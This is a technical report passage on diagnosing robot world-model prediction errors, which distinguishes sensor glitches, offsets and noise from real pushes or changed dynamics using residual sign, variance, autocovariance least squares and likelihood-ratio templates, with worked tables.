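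The training data in both experiments contained process noise but no observation noise. A robot usually has to learn from noisy readings, which flatten the learned model's slope. In a straight-line fit with a state variance of 9 in the training data and a sensor noise variance of 1, a true slope of 0.9 is learned as about 0.81. A later false reading then has a slightly smaller effect on the next prediction, but the model also makes errors when the sensors are working perfectly. *Accounting for Input Noise in Gaussian Process Parameter Retrieval* (2020) describes a method that uses the slope of the fitted function to correct for input noise during training.

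### Four disturbances under two predictors

A single channel with A = 0.9 is enough to compare the causes. Suppose the state is at 0, no action is applied, and the model is exact. If the state is moved away from 0 and then left alone, its distance from 0 shrinks by 10% at every step. The four causes are a sensor glitch of 10, a push that moves the state by 10, a lasting sensor offset of 10, and a new constant force that adds 1 to the state at every step.

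For the direct predictor, the residuals follow from the formula above. A filtering predictor needs one more quantity, because its past errors carry over into later predictions. Let d(t) be the true state minus the predicted state. *A Robust Fault Detection Filter for Linear Time-Varying System with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2025) gives a general rule for how this error develops. For one channel and an exact model, it becomes

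d(t+1) = A(1 − K) d(t) − A K v(t) + w(t) + [f′ − f]

e(t) = d(t) + v(t)

With K = 1, this reduces to the formula for the direct predictor. With A = 0.9 and K = 0.5, both A(1 − K) and AK equal 0.45. So 45% of the old prediction error carries over at each step, and 45% of any false reading enters the next prediction error with the opposite sign.

The table was calculated for this report and leaves out ordinary noise. In a linear system, a fault adds its own sequence to the residuals that noise alone would produce, as *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (2026) shows for the Kalman filter.

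| Disturbance | Readings | Residuals, direct predictor | Residuals, filtering predictor (K = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor glitch of 10 | 10, 0, 0 | +10, −9, 0 | +10, −4.5, −2.0, fading to 0 |
| Push of 10 | 10, 9, 8.1 | +10, 0, 0 | +10, +4.5, +2.0, fading to 0 |
| Lasting sensor offset of 10 | 10, 10, 10 | +10, +1, +1 | +10, +5.5, +3.5, settling at +1.8 |
| New constant force of 1 | 1, 1.9, 2.7 | +1, +1, +1 | +1, +1.45, +1.65, settling at +1.8 |

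**Glitch.** Both predictions are 0, but the sensor reads 10. The direct predictor treats the 10 as the true state and predicts 9. The sensor has recovered and reads 0, so the residual is −9. The next prediction starts from this correct reading, and there is no further error. The filtering predictor moves its estimate only halfway, to 5, and predicts 4.5, so its second residual is −4.5. But it also moves only halfway back at each step, so the effect of the false reading takes several steps to fade.

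**Push.** After the push, the true state is 10, then falls to 9 and 8.1. The direct predictor starts from 10 and predicts both values correctly. The filtering predictor again moves its estimate to 5, so it predicts 4.5 when the true value is 9. Its residuals stay positive until the estimate catches up.

After the first step, the filtering predictor's residuals for the glitch and the push have the same sizes and opposite signs. A monitor that squared the residuals could not tell the two apart. The sizes match exactly only because K = 0.5. With K = 0.25, the glitch gives residuals of +10, −2.3 and −1.5, while the push gives +10, +6.8 and +4.6.

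**Offset.** The direct predictor's first residual is +10, as for the glitch. The predictor then starts from 10 and predicts 9, but the next reading is 10 again, so the residual is +1. The reading is still 10 too high, but the input now has the same error, which raises the prediction by 9 and cancels most of the offset in the residual. The filtering predictor absorbs the offset more slowly, so its residuals shrink gradually from 10 to 1.8. By then its estimate is badly wrong, since the true state has been 0 throughout.

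**Force.** The state rises from 1 to 1.9, then 2.7, and eventually approaches 10, where the force balances the natural decay. The direct predictor starts from the correct state each time, so its residual contains only the latest unit of force. The filtering predictor's estimate lags behind the state, so its residual also includes part of the earlier movement and grows from 1 to 1.8.

The offset and the force produce different residuals only in the first few steps. After that, the residuals are the same because in both cases the model predicts decay but the reading stays at 10.

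The other causes can be built from these rows. A rise in sensor noise is a series of glitches with random sizes and signs, so its residuals are overlapping copies of the glitch row. A motor that loses strength acts like a force whose size changes with the command.

### An older version from flight control

Control engineers worked out the general form of this table in the 1970s, for aircraft with failing sensors and control surfaces. In *Analytical Studies of the Generalized Likelihood Ratio Technique for Failure Detection*, Chow (1976) derives the residuals of a Kalman filter with any number of channels after a "sensor jump", a "state jump", a "sensor step" and a "state step". These are the glitch, push, offset and force. With one channel, A = 0.9 and K = 0.5, his formulas give the filtering column above. In *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital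 Flight Control System*, Bueno, Chow and colleagues call each of these residual sequences a failure signature. They chose these four failures partly because they are simple to analyse, and expected detectors for them to pick up other failures too.

Chow also shows that evidence from a jump levels off if the system and the filter are stable. The residuals fade, so waiting longer improves neither the chance of detecting the jump nor the estimate of its size. Evidence from a step can keep growing because the residuals settle at a nonzero value. In the example above, the glitch's squared residuals total about 125 under the filtering predictor, with 100 of that from the first time step. The constant force starts with a squared residual of only 1, but its total exceeds the glitch's after about 40 time steps.

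Robust statistics has a similar distinction. *Optimally Robust Kalman Filtering at Work* (2010) distinguishes additive outliers, which corrupt a reading but not the state, from innovation outliers, which enter the state and propagate through it. But the term "innovation outlier" in its broad sense covers both pushes and lasting shifts, so it does not separate a push from a change in dynamics.

The signatures also depend on which parts of the state have sensors. According to Chow, a sensor failure is always detectable in principle because it acts directly on a reading. A push on a part of the state that never affects any reading does not change the residual.

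Even a push that shows up in the residuals can look like a lasting change. Chow gives an example with two state variables and one sensor, which could describe a frictionless cart with a sensor for its position but not its speed. A single push changes the cart's speed, so the cart moves the same extra distance at every step from then on. A floor that starts carrying the cart along at a constant rate, and keeps doing so, produces identical residuals.

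### Where the linear formula fails

The term A v(t) treats the model as linear over the range of the sensor error. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues note that this approximation may fail if the dynamics vary over distances smaller than the noise.

**Contacts.** If a walking robot's foot is 1 millimetre above the floor and the sensor reads 2 millimetres too low, the model may predict a ground force that doesn't exist yet. This can happen whenever a foot lands, and the resulting error in the predicted motion has little to do with the size of the sensor error. *DynaMimic* (2026), a world model for humanoid robots, has the same ambiguity between a wrist that hovers near the floor and one that bears weight. Its force predictor tells them apart by using the commanded action as well as the movement of the limbs.

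A contact can reverse the sign of an error. If two balls fall at the same speed, one slightly above the other, the lower ball lands first and is already rising when the other lands, so the ball that was higher is now lower. *Saltation Matrices* (2023), a tutorial on systems with sudden events, explains why the ordinary slope misses this reversal. The impact itself changes only the velocity, and the position error changes because the balls land at different times. If a glitch makes a falling ball seem too high just before it bounces, an accurate direct predictor will place it too low afterwards. The second residual is then positive, like the first, instead of reversing as in the table.

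Contacts also increase model error. In *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026), one-step predictors that ignored contact accumulated errors until their forecasts drifted far from the real motion. A monitor that makes long forecasts with such a model could wrongly flag this drift as a lasting change in the dynamics.

**Latent codes.** When a world model predicts latent codes, a sensor error passes through the encoder before it reaches the residual. The encoder may amplify the error in some situations and suppress it in others, so a constant error in the readings can produce a varying error in the code.

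*Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) measured latent residuals on four simulated robot tasks, with either a shifted camera or a different starting position for the robot. Moving a camera changes the images but not the physics, so it resembles a sensor offset. In one kitchen task, the residuals were higher with the shifted camera through most of the episode. In a living-room task, they rose gradually as the robot progressed, although the table would suggest a steady value. A monitor could easily have misclassified that rise as a growing change in the dynamics.

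Some latent models encode one observation and then forecast many steps without encoding another. This keeps later sensor noise out of the forecast, but an error in the first observation affects the whole forecast. In the three-body forecasts of *Identify then Realize* (2026), the accuracy of such models declined relatively gradually over time but still depended on the level of observation noise, which had affected both the codes and the dynamics the models learned.

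A monitor that compares codes using the KL divergence between DreamerV3's prior and posterior can't detect that one error reversed the last, because the divergence is never negative.

**Actions based on a bad reading.** The table holds only if nobody acts on the readings, but a robot's policy does. Suppose the policy responds to each reading by pushing the state back by half the measured amount. After a glitch of 10, it applies an action of −5, and the true state moves from 0 to −5.

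If the direct predictor receives the action as input, its residuals don't change. It predicts 9 − 5 = 4, the sensor correctly reads −5, and the residual is −9 as before. If it doesn't receive the action, it predicts 9 and the residual is −14. The next residual is +2.5 instead of 0, because the policy has taken a second action to correct the first. Even with a complete record of actions, these actions may take the robot into states that are rare in the model's training data, where model error is larger.

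A monitor that checks only whether readings match their target can miss a lasting offset. In *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer*, Ait Ziane, Zasadzinski and colleagues (2026) simulated a device that uses an electric current to make hydrogen from water. After 30 seconds, its current sensor began to read 2 amperes too high. The controller reduced the real current until the reading returned to its target. This left the real current, which determines how much hydrogen the device makes, 2 amperes too low.

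Ait Ziane and colleagues detected the fault by comparing the reading with the control input needed to maintain it. They then subtracted the estimated offset, and the real current returned to its target. The method also worked for an offset of −4 amperes while the supply voltage varied. But it treats any mismatch as a sensor error. If the electrolyser itself had deteriorated and needed a different input for the same current, the method would probably have altered accurate readings from a working sensor.

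## Size and variance: what the magnitude of the error reveals

Most monitors for world models raise an alarm when the size of the error exceeds a threshold, regardless of the residuals' sign or order. Three recent monitors of this kind differ mainly in how they set the threshold and what happens after an alarm.

### Three monitors that threshold the error

The DreamerV3 monitor of Domberg and Schildbach is the simplest. It tracks errors in predicted rewards as well as predicted readings, and it treats any departure from the training conditions as an anomaly. An operator could link it to an emergency stop. Besides the changes described earlier, Domberg and Schildbach pushed a simulated spacecraft sideways while the agent watched only camera images. The difference between the predicted and real images showed where the spacecraft had left its expected path.

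The quadcopter experiment shows how much a threshold depends on the system. In simulation, the error stayed below 0.25 in normal flight and peaked above 0.5 when a sudden force hit the quadcopter. The real quadcopter's error was larger and fluctuated more throughout the flight, partly because it climbed more slowly than the simulated one. Some of the changes Domberg and Schildbach tried did not raise the average error above its normal fluctuations, although individual readings often deviated visibly. They never corrupted a sensor, and they report error curves but no detection or false-alarm rates.

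In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023, final version 2025), Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues derive the threshold from the world model's training objective, so it needs no tuning. They worked mainly with DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. Training reduces the KL divergence between the model's prior and posterior, so this divergence should be small in normal operation.

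To decide how small, the monitor computes two more versions of the latent code, one from the image with a blank memory and one from neither image nor memory. It raises an alarm when

D(posterior, prior) > D(posterior, neither) − D(posterior, image only)

where D is the KL divergence. The right side measures how much closer the image alone comes to the posterior than no information does. A normal image is informative, so the right side is large and the surprise on the left stays below it. If an image is worse than no information, the right side turns negative and the alarm follows automatically, because a KL divergence is never negative. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues describe the inequality as a useful approximation, not a strict guarantee.

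They define a novelty as a sudden, permanent change in either the observations or the rules by which the state changes. This definition excludes glitches but puts lasting sensor faults and changed dynamics in one category. They tested their method on a grid world, four Atari games and four simulated robots seen through a camera. In unaltered environments, its false-alarm rate was at most 1%. They also ran Danesh and Fern's detector for comparison, and its rate averaged 28% on the robots and 31% on the games.

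Two of the tests used the game *Freeway*, in which the player crosses a busy road. In one, the cars became invisible but kept moving, so only the picture was wrong. In the other, the cars froze, which changed the dynamics. The AUROC was at least 0.99 for the invisible cars and 0.985 for the frozen ones, and the alarm came almost immediately in both.

The robot tests included random noise in the images, with a standard deviation of 5 or 30 (presumably on the 0–255 brightness scale), and changes in friction or joint damping. The table gives the AUROC for each.

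| Simulated robot | Weak noise | Strong noise | Smaller change in dynamics | Larger change in dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (damping) | 0.853 | ≥ 0.99 | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Quadruped (damping) | 0.839 | ≥ 0.99 | 0.512 | 0.507 |
| Humanoid (friction) | 0.755 | ≥ 0.99 | 0.748 | 0.845 |
| Walker (friction) | 0.573 | 0.911 | 0.961 | ≥ 0.99 |

On the quadruped, the monitor easily detected even weak noise but performed close to chance on the damping changes. On the walker, it detected friction changes more easily than noise. A high score therefore does not indicate whether noise or changed dynamics caused the error.

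Model error also caused false alarms. In a grid-world test with a disabled goal, the monitor often flagged ordinary views near a door that the agent had rarely seen in training. The monitor's accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.91 after Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues trained the agent from both sides of the map.

Examining each side of the inequality separately might reveal more about the cause than the alarm alone does. A corrupted image should lower the right side, whereas changed dynamics with familiar-looking images should mainly raise the left. Nobody appears to have tested this.

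The third monitor, described in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026), averages the absolute error over 15 predicted steps and all sensor channels, and tracks the reward error separately. It keeps a rolling mean and standard deviation of both. If either error moves more than three standard deviations from its mean, the agent starts fine-tuning its world model and policy only on new data.

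They tried this on three robots:

- A simulated walker lost half the gear ratio in one random joint. Most measures were returning to their earlier levels within 10,000 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time.
- The three motors in one hind leg of ANYmal, a simulated quadruped, fell to a third of their former speed. Walking stabilised after about 5,000 steps on average over nine runs. In one further run, it never did.
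- A real model car received a world model and policy trained in simulation. The mismatch between simulation and reality set off the alarm, and driving stabilised after about 10,000 steps, or eight minutes.

Domberg and Schildbach then put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip. The reward fell by about 20% as the car slipped in corners, but the average observation error hardly rose, and only its standard deviation increased. The error in the car's angular velocity had a clear peak, but averaging over all the channels diluted it.

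The three-standard-deviation rule would raise false alarms often. Even if the values were independent and normally distributed, they would break the rule about once in 370 steps, or every 18 seconds on a car that takes 20 steps a second. The real errors overlap in time, so false alarms would come in clusters. A rolling baseline also adapts to lasting changes. If a sensor becomes permanently noisier, the larger errors soon enter the rolling mean and standard deviation and the alarm stops, but by then fine-tuning has started.

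None of the three studies tested whether the size of the error can distinguish sensor noise from changed dynamics. Domberg and Schildbach did not test faulty sensors in either of their papers, and Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues counted an alarm for either cause as a success.

Danesh and Fern's benchmark allows a rough comparison of how detectable sensor faults and altered dynamics are. The AUROC, averaged over their four predictors, was 92 to 96 for sensor faults and 77 to 83 for altered dynamics, depending on the task. The altered dynamics usually reduced the agent's reward more, so the more harmful anomalies were harder to detect. But they chose the strength of each anomaly by hand, and a milder sensor fault or a stronger wind could reverse this result.

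### Equal energy from noise and from a steady bias

An identity from basic statistics explains why size is ambiguous. Over any window of residuals,

mean squared residual = (mean residual)² + variance

The left side is the residual energy. The same energy can come from residuals that scatter widely around zero or from residuals that stay close to one nonzero value. Here are two windows of ten steps:

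| Window | Residuals | Mean | Variance | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | +3, −1, −2, +1, 0, −3, +2, +1, −2, +1 | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Steady bias | +2, +2, +1, +2, +2, +2, +2, +1, +2, +2 | 1.8 | 0.16 | 3.4 |

A monitor that thresholds the energy gives both windows the same score. Absolute errors, which Domberg and Schildbach use, barely separate the windows, averaging 1.6 in the first and 1.8 in the second. A monitor that keeps the signs of the errors can tell the windows apart by computing the mean and variance separately.

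Smaller biases take longer to detect. If the residuals are independent with a variance of 3.4, the mean of ten of them has a standard deviation of 0.58. A bias of 1.8 is about three times that, but a bias of 0.5 would need about 120 steps to reach the same ratio. Even then, a nonzero mean doesn't identify the cause, because a sensor offset and a new constant force can eventually produce the same constant residual.

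### How sensor noise widens the spread

Extra zero-mean sensor noise increases the variance of the residuals without changing their mean. With a direct predictor, the noise in each reading enters two residuals, so increasing the noise variance by ΔR increases the residual variance by (1 + A²)ΔR. With A = 0.9, the factor is 1.81.

For a filtering predictor with the same A and a fixed gain of 0.5, the factor is about 1.25, because only part of each false reading enters the next prediction. But extra random motion of the true state has exactly the same factor in that filter, so equal increases in the variance of the two kinds of noise would raise the residual variance by the same amount.

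The next table compares how several lasting causes affect the residuals of a direct predictor with A = 0.9, after any initial jump. The entries follow from the residual formula in the previous section.

| Lasting cause | Change in mean | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise variance rises by 1 | 0 | +1.81 |
| Sensor offset of 10 | +1 | 0 |
| New constant force of 1 | +1 | 0 |
| New random gusts with a variance of 1.81 | 0 | +1.81 |
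| Motor at half strength, with commands alternating between +2.7 and −2.7 | 0 | +1.82 |

The last row gives a serious reason not to treat a wider spread as a sign of sensor noise. The weak motor produces an error of −1.35 on one command and +1.35 on the next, so the errors cancel in the mean but add to the variance. Walking robots swing their legs back and forth, so many of their faults should produce the same pattern. When a real car had socks on its wheels, the change in dynamics also showed up mainly as spread.

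A wider spread with an unchanged mean is evidence against a constant force or a fixed sensor offset. To distinguish a noisy sensor from gusts or a weak motor, the monitor needs other evidence, such as the order of the residuals or their relation to the commands.

### Tests for a change in variance

The CUSUM of squares is a standard test for a change in spread. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean from the residuals and square them.
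2. At each point in the window, compute the share of the total sum of squares that has accumulated so far.
3. Compare this with the share of time that has passed, and find the largest gap.

If the variance of the residuals is constant, their running sum of squares grows roughly in proportion to time. Suppose a window has 100 residuals, with variance 1 in the first half and 4 in the second. Halfway through, the sum is about 50 out of a final total of about 250, or 20%, which is 30 percentage points below the 50% expected under constant variance. For independent, normally distributed residuals with constant variance, the largest gap would exceed about 19 points in only 5% of such windows. A gap of 30 points is therefore good evidence that the variance changed, and the position of the largest gap estimates when it changed.

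A running version suits a robot that needs an alarm immediately. At each step, the monitor divides the squared residual by its normal variance, subtracts 1.5, and adds the result to a sum that it never lets fall below zero. In normal operation, each step adds −0.5 on average, so the sum stays near zero. If the variance doubles, each step adds +0.5 on average, and the sum passes a threshold of 10 after about 20 steps.

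The first step of the window test matters because a shift in the mean also increases the squared residuals. The running version needs a mean that follows such shifts, or it will count a steady bias as extra variance. A single sensor glitch of 10 gives a direct predictor residuals of +10 and −9, whose squares total 181, more than 100 normal residuals with a variance of 1 contribute together. Capping each residual at, say, three standard deviations prevents one bad reading from deciding the result. Slow changes are also hard to detect, and *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) includes a variance detector in its study of gradual sensor drift.

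### False alarms from a misjudged variance

A test for a change in the mean also depends on the variance, because a shift counts as a change only if it is large compared with the noise. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) shows what happens when the assumed noise level is wrong. For each possible change point, the paper's detector compares the averages before and after, and divides the difference by a multiple of the assumed standard deviation. When the detector raises an alarm, it discards the older data and restarts its estimate.

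The researchers tested the detector on processor-usage records from Amazon's cloud service. It performed best with the standard deviation set to 1, the value they had estimated from the data beforehand. With 1 or 4, it followed the changing average and made only brief errors after each change. With 0.5, it raised so many false alarms that it kept restarting, and its cumulative error diverged.

A rough calculation shows that assuming half the true standard deviation makes false alarms far more likely. After 100 observations, with the settings Gafni and colleagues used, the threshold is about 6.1 standard deviations. If the noise is normally distributed, a single before-and-after comparison would pass it by chance about once in a billion times. If the assumed standard deviation is half the true one, the threshold is only about 3 true standard deviations, and the chance rises to about 1 in 400.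 The detector makes many such comparisons at every step, so the chance of at least one false alarm is higher still.

A monitor has the same problem when its sensor deteriorates after calibration. If the true standard deviation doubles, the stored value is half what it should be, and a test for a shifted mean starts to raise alarms even though only the spread has changed. An agent that treats these alarms as evidence of changed dynamics would repeatedly discard good data. Overestimating the noise causes fewer false alarms but makes real changes slower to detect. A monitor should therefore check for a change in variance before attributing an alarm to a shifted mean.

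### World models that predict their own variance

The normal size of the error also varies from moment to moment, so no fixed threshold could separate the gear fault from the ordinary pick-up in Domberg and Schildbach's robot-arm experiment. A world model that predicts its own uncertainty offers one way to solve this problem.

*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* describes one for monitoring a crane. For each reading, the model outputs a predicted value and a standard deviation σ. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for one reading with error e is, apart from a constant,

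log σ + e² / (2σ²)

The first term penalises a σ that is needlessly large, and the second penalises one that is too small for the actual error. The monitor divides each absolute error by its σ, averages the results over a window, and compares them with values from runs known to be normal.

In the robot-arm example, suppose the model had predicted a σ of 0.75 during the pick-up and 0.2 while the arm held the ball. Dividing each error by its σ would turn the pick-up error of 1.5 into a score of 2 and the fault's error of 1.0 into a score of 5. A threshold between those scores would then flag the fault but not the pick-up.

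Comparing the error with the model's predicted σ accounts for the noise that the model has learned to expect. It doesn't identify the cause of any extra error, because a newly noisy gyroscope and a newly weak motor can both produce errors larger than σ. The crane experiments don't show whether the size of the error can distinguish these causes, because the team screened out runs with perception failures such as a blocked camera. The experiments included 80 normal runs, 40 with a collision and 120 with a slowed or stopped motor.

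They did, however, compare accurate motion tracking with much noisier camera estimates. A simple statistical detector scored an average precision of 0.40 on the accurate data and 0.22 on the noisy data, where random scores would give 0.17. AWARE's lead over the best competing method grew from 3% with accurate data to 26% with noisy data. AWARE also estimates the crane's physical parameters, so the predicted σ may account for only part of that lead.

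### Recovering the two noise variances

The residual variance combines the observation noise R and the process noise Q, but a second equation can separate them. *On the identification of variances and adaptive Kalman filtering* (Mehra, 1970) uses the correlations between residuals at different times to test whether a Kalman filter is working optimally and, if it is not, to estimate Q and R.

Li and Deng (2026), in *Outlier-robust Autocovariance Least Square Estimation via Iteratively Reweighted Least Square*, set out the modern version, autocovariance least squares:

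1. Run a filter with a fixed gain and record its residuals.
2. Compute their variance, and the covariance between residuals one step apart, two steps apart, and so on.
3. Write each of these as a weighted sum of Q and R. The weights follow from the system's equations and the gain.
4. Find the values of Q and R, neither of them negative, that fit all the equations best.

For a direct predictor with one channel and an accurate model, two equations from the previous section are enough. They give the variance of the residuals, C₀, and the covariance of neighbouring ones, C₁:

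C₀ = Q + (1 + A²)R

C₁ = −A R

so R = −C₁/A, and Q is what remains of C₀. The first three rows below show the method working with A = 0.9. In the fourth, the sensor and process noise are normal but the true dynamics have changed, so that the state keeps only 50% of its value at each step instead of 90%. The predictor still uses 0.9.

| Situation | C₀ | C₁ | Estimated R | Estimated Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
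| Normal (R = 1, Q = 1) | 2.81 | −0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisier sensor (R = 2, Q = 1) | 4.62 | −1.80 | 2 | 1 |
| More random motion (R = 1, Q = 2.81) | 4.62 | −0.90 | 1 | 2.81 |
| Changed dynamics (R = 1, Q = 1) | 3.02 | −1.19 | 1.33 | 0.62 |

The second and third rows have the same residual variance, so a monitor that tracks only the size of the residuals could not tell them apart. Their covariances differ by 0.9, and the method identifies the right cause in each. But it needs a fair amount of data, because the difference is less than two standard errors with 100 residuals and more than three with 400. A robot that takes 50 steps a second collects 400 residuals in eight seconds.

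The method fails in the fourth row because the equations in step 3 assume that A is correct, and here it isn't. The method attributes the changed dynamics to a sensor that has become a third noisier, although the sensor is fine. The covariance of residuals two steps apart could reveal the mistake, since it is −0.15 when it should be zero, but you would need about 2,000 residuals for a difference that small to reach even two standard errors.

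Besides a correct model, Mehra assumed a constant system with stationary random inputs, so the noise variances must stay the same throughout the data. An agent can still compare estimates from before and after a suspected change, but an estimate from a window that spans the change mixes the old and new variances. The method also needs a stable filter and enough independent equations to determine every unknown variance. A neural world model meets these conditions only roughly, because its sensitivity A changes with the state.

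Control engineers have disagreed about the exact conditions for decades. According to *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* (2015), work in 2006 used counterexamples to show that Mehra's conditions on the system are neither necessary nor sufficient. The same work introduced the constrained least-squares version, which gave smaller variance estimates and ruled out negative ones. *On the Identification of Noise Covariances and Adaptive Kalman Filtering* still describes the conditions as disputed, and derives a necessary and sufficient condition from the rank of a matrix of residual covariances.

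Glitches can ruin the estimates even when the model is right. In the example above, a single glitch of 10 among 100 readings adds about 1.81 to C₀ and subtracts about 0.9 from C₁. This produces the second row of the table, so one bad reading looks like a doubling of the sensor's noise variance. Li and Deng first filter out heavily contaminated residuals, then fit Q and R repeatedly, each time giving less weight to the covariances that fit badly. In their simulations with outliers, this made the error in the estimated variances more than 100 times smaller than with the standard method.

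Unknown changes in the dynamics are harder to remove. Kong, Sukkarieh and colleagues (2022), in *The Noise Covariances of Linear Gaussian Systems with Unknown Inputs*, studied linear systems whose equations are known except for an arbitrary extra input, such as the effect of a fault. The residuals contain this input as well as the noise, so Kong and colleagues first transformed them to cancel the input. They proved that autocovariance least squares can never uniquely determine Q and R from what is left, and that knowing one of the two is not enough to find the other. They left open whether other correlation-based methods could do better.

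Retraining the world model on the new data doesn't automatically solve this, because the agent then has to learn the dynamics and the noise variances from the same readings. *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification* (2026) examines the extra ambiguity this creates. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, the means and covariances of the readings fully determine their distribution, so if two combinations of dynamics and noise produce the same ones, more readings of the same kind can't show which is right.

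## Sign: does the next error reverse or repeat?

A monitor that keeps the sign of each residual can often distinguish a false reading from a real jump by waiting one more step. In the single-channel example with A = 0.9, a direct predictor had residuals of +10 and −9 after a sensor glitch of 10, and +10 and 0 after a push of 10. With the filtering predictor, the second residual was −4.5 after the glitch and +4.5 after the push.

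### Additive and innovational outliers

Since the 1970s, statisticians have made the same distinction between two kinds of outlier in time series: additive outliers, which corrupt one reading, and innovational outliers, which enter the process itself. *Robustification of Elliott's on-line EM algorithm for HMMs* (2013) traces the two terms to Fox (1972) and broadens their definitions for models with a hidden state. Its additive class includes cases where an unrelated value replaces the reading, as when a loose connector returns zero.

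*Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series* (Chen and Liu, 1993) covers four types of outlier. The table shows what an outlier of each type, with size 1, adds to the residuals of a series with A = 0.9.

| Type | Effect on the readings | Added residuals | Nearest cause here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | One reading is wrong | 1, −0.9, 0, 0 | Sensor glitch |
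| Innovational outlier | A shock enters the process and fades with it | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Push |
| Level shift | All later readings move by the same amount | 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Sensor offset |
| Temporary change | An error shrinks by 30% per step | 1, −0.2, −0.14, −0.10 | Sensor that recovers gradually |

Chen and Liu's procedure finds outliers of all four types in a recorded series:

1. Fit the time-series model and compute its residuals.
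2. At every time step, estimate the size of each type of outlier and divide it by its standard error.
3. If the largest result passes a threshold, record that outlier, subtract its effect and return to step 2.
4. When no more appear, estimate all the sizes together, drop the weak ones and refit the model to the corrected series.

According to Chen and Liu, earlier procedures, including one by Tsay (1988), worked well for large, isolated outliers. But outliers also distort the fitted model, and neighbouring outliers distort each other's estimated sizes, so step 4 handles them jointly. Outliers can also inflate the estimated noise level enough to go undetected. Chen and Liu therefore consider more robust estimates of that level, such as one based on the median size of the residuals.

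All four patterns begin with 1, so they give identical estimates for the newest observation. Chen and Liu conclude that the type of an outlier at the end of a series cannot be identified from the data. A robot's newest observation is always the last in its series, and the robot has to choose its next action before the informative residual arrives.

After a large error, a filter can keep both explanations open. Fisch, Eckley and Fearnhead (2020), in *Innovative And Additive Outlier Robust Kalman Filtering With A Robust Particle Filter*, point out that the true state is near the old estimate if the reading was false, and far from it if the state jumped. Many robust filters assume one kind of outlier or blend the two explanations into a single estimate. A filter designed to resist false readings then does worse than an ordinary Kalman filter after a real jump, because it corrects its estimate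 even less.

Fisch and colleagues' filter runs several Kalman filters in parallel, each based on a different assumption about which noise terms contained an outlier, and reweights them as readings arrive. It can also use later readings to reassess earlier steps, which helps when a shock affects a trend. For example, a small change in a cart's speed may not produce an outlying position until many readings later.

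### What a reversal does not prove

A reversal shows that the effect did not carry over to the next step, but the event may still have been real. Silva (2012) says in *Detection of additive outliers in Poisson INteger-valued AutoRegressive time series* that an additive outlier can be a measurement error or an impulse from some unspecified outside source. One of Silva's series counts page visits on a web server, where a brief burst of real visitors would look like a counting error.

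*Comments on "Challenges of cellwise outliers"* (Agostinelli, 2026) shows that in a series with A = 0.9, an additive outlier of 10 produces exactly the same readings as a shock of +10 followed one step later by a shock of −9. For example, if a robot's wheel rolls over a pebble, its body may really rise and drop back within two readings, and the height sensor's record could look the same as a glitch. More generally, Agostinelli notes that several combinations of outliers can always explain the same series.

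A monitor can still choose the explanation with fewer events, which is one glitch rather than two pushes. If pushes are rare and independent, two in a row with just the right sizes are very unlikely. Pushes on a wheel rolling over gravel aren't independent, so there is much less reason to favor a glitch there.

### Matching the residuals to a template

The generalized likelihood ratio test compares the whole sequence of residuals with what each cause would produce. Willsky and Jones (1976), in *A generalized likelihood ratio approach to the detection and estimation of jumps*, developed it for linear systems whose state jumps by an unknown amount at an unknown time. Willsky (1984), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, sets out a version for several kinds of change:

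1. Run one predictor that assumes normal conditions, and record its residuals r.
2. For each cause, calculate in advance the residuals that an event of size 1 would add. This sequence is the template g.
3. For each cause and each possible starting time, multiply the template and the residuals entry by entry and add up the products. This gives g·r.
4. Compute the score (g·r)² / (g·g), and raise an alarm if the highest score passes a threshold.

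Dividing by g·g, the sum of the template's squared entries, prevents a template from scoring highest just because its entries are large. The estimated size of the event is (g·r) / (g·g).

Suppose the normal residuals are independent with a variance of 1, and a direct predictor with A = 0.9 produces the residuals 6, −5.2, 0.3 and −0.4. For the glitch template, g·r is 6 + 0.9 × 5.2 = 10.68 and g·g is 1.81, so the score is 10.68² / 1.81 = 63.0. The table shows how the scores of four causes change over time.

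| Cause | Template | After 1 residual | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor glitch | 1, −0.9, 0, 0 | 36.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| Push | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Sensor offset | 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 36.0 | 29.7 | 29.0 |
| Constant force | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 36.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Each cause's score is the part of the residuals' total energy that its template accounts for. The four causes have equal scores after the first residual, as Chen and Liu's result implies, and the second residual separates them. The total energy of all four residuals is 63.3. A glitch of about 5.9 leaves only 0.3 of this unexplained, while the best-fitting push leaves 27.3, far more than the roughly 3 that noise alone would leave. The two scores differ by 27, so the residuals are more than 700,000 times as probable under the best-fitting glitch as under the best-fitting push.

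Smaller events are much harder to classify. Choosing between the glitch and push templates misclassifies about 7% of glitches and 14% of pushes when the event is three times the noise's standard deviation, and about 0.2% and 2% when it is six times. Gustafsson shows how to calculate such probabilities for linear systems with a single fault whose time profile is known, and suggests using them to choose and place sensors.

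The test can identify the correct cause only if it has a template for it. Suppose a glitch corrupts two readings in a row by 10. The residuals are then +10, +1 and −9, because the reversal comes only when the sensor recovers. The one-reading glitch template, started at the first residual, scores 46 and the push template scores 100, so the test would report a push. A template for a two-reading glitch, (1, 0.1, −0.9), would score 182 and fit all three residuals exactly. A practical monitor therefore needs templates for glitches of several lengths.

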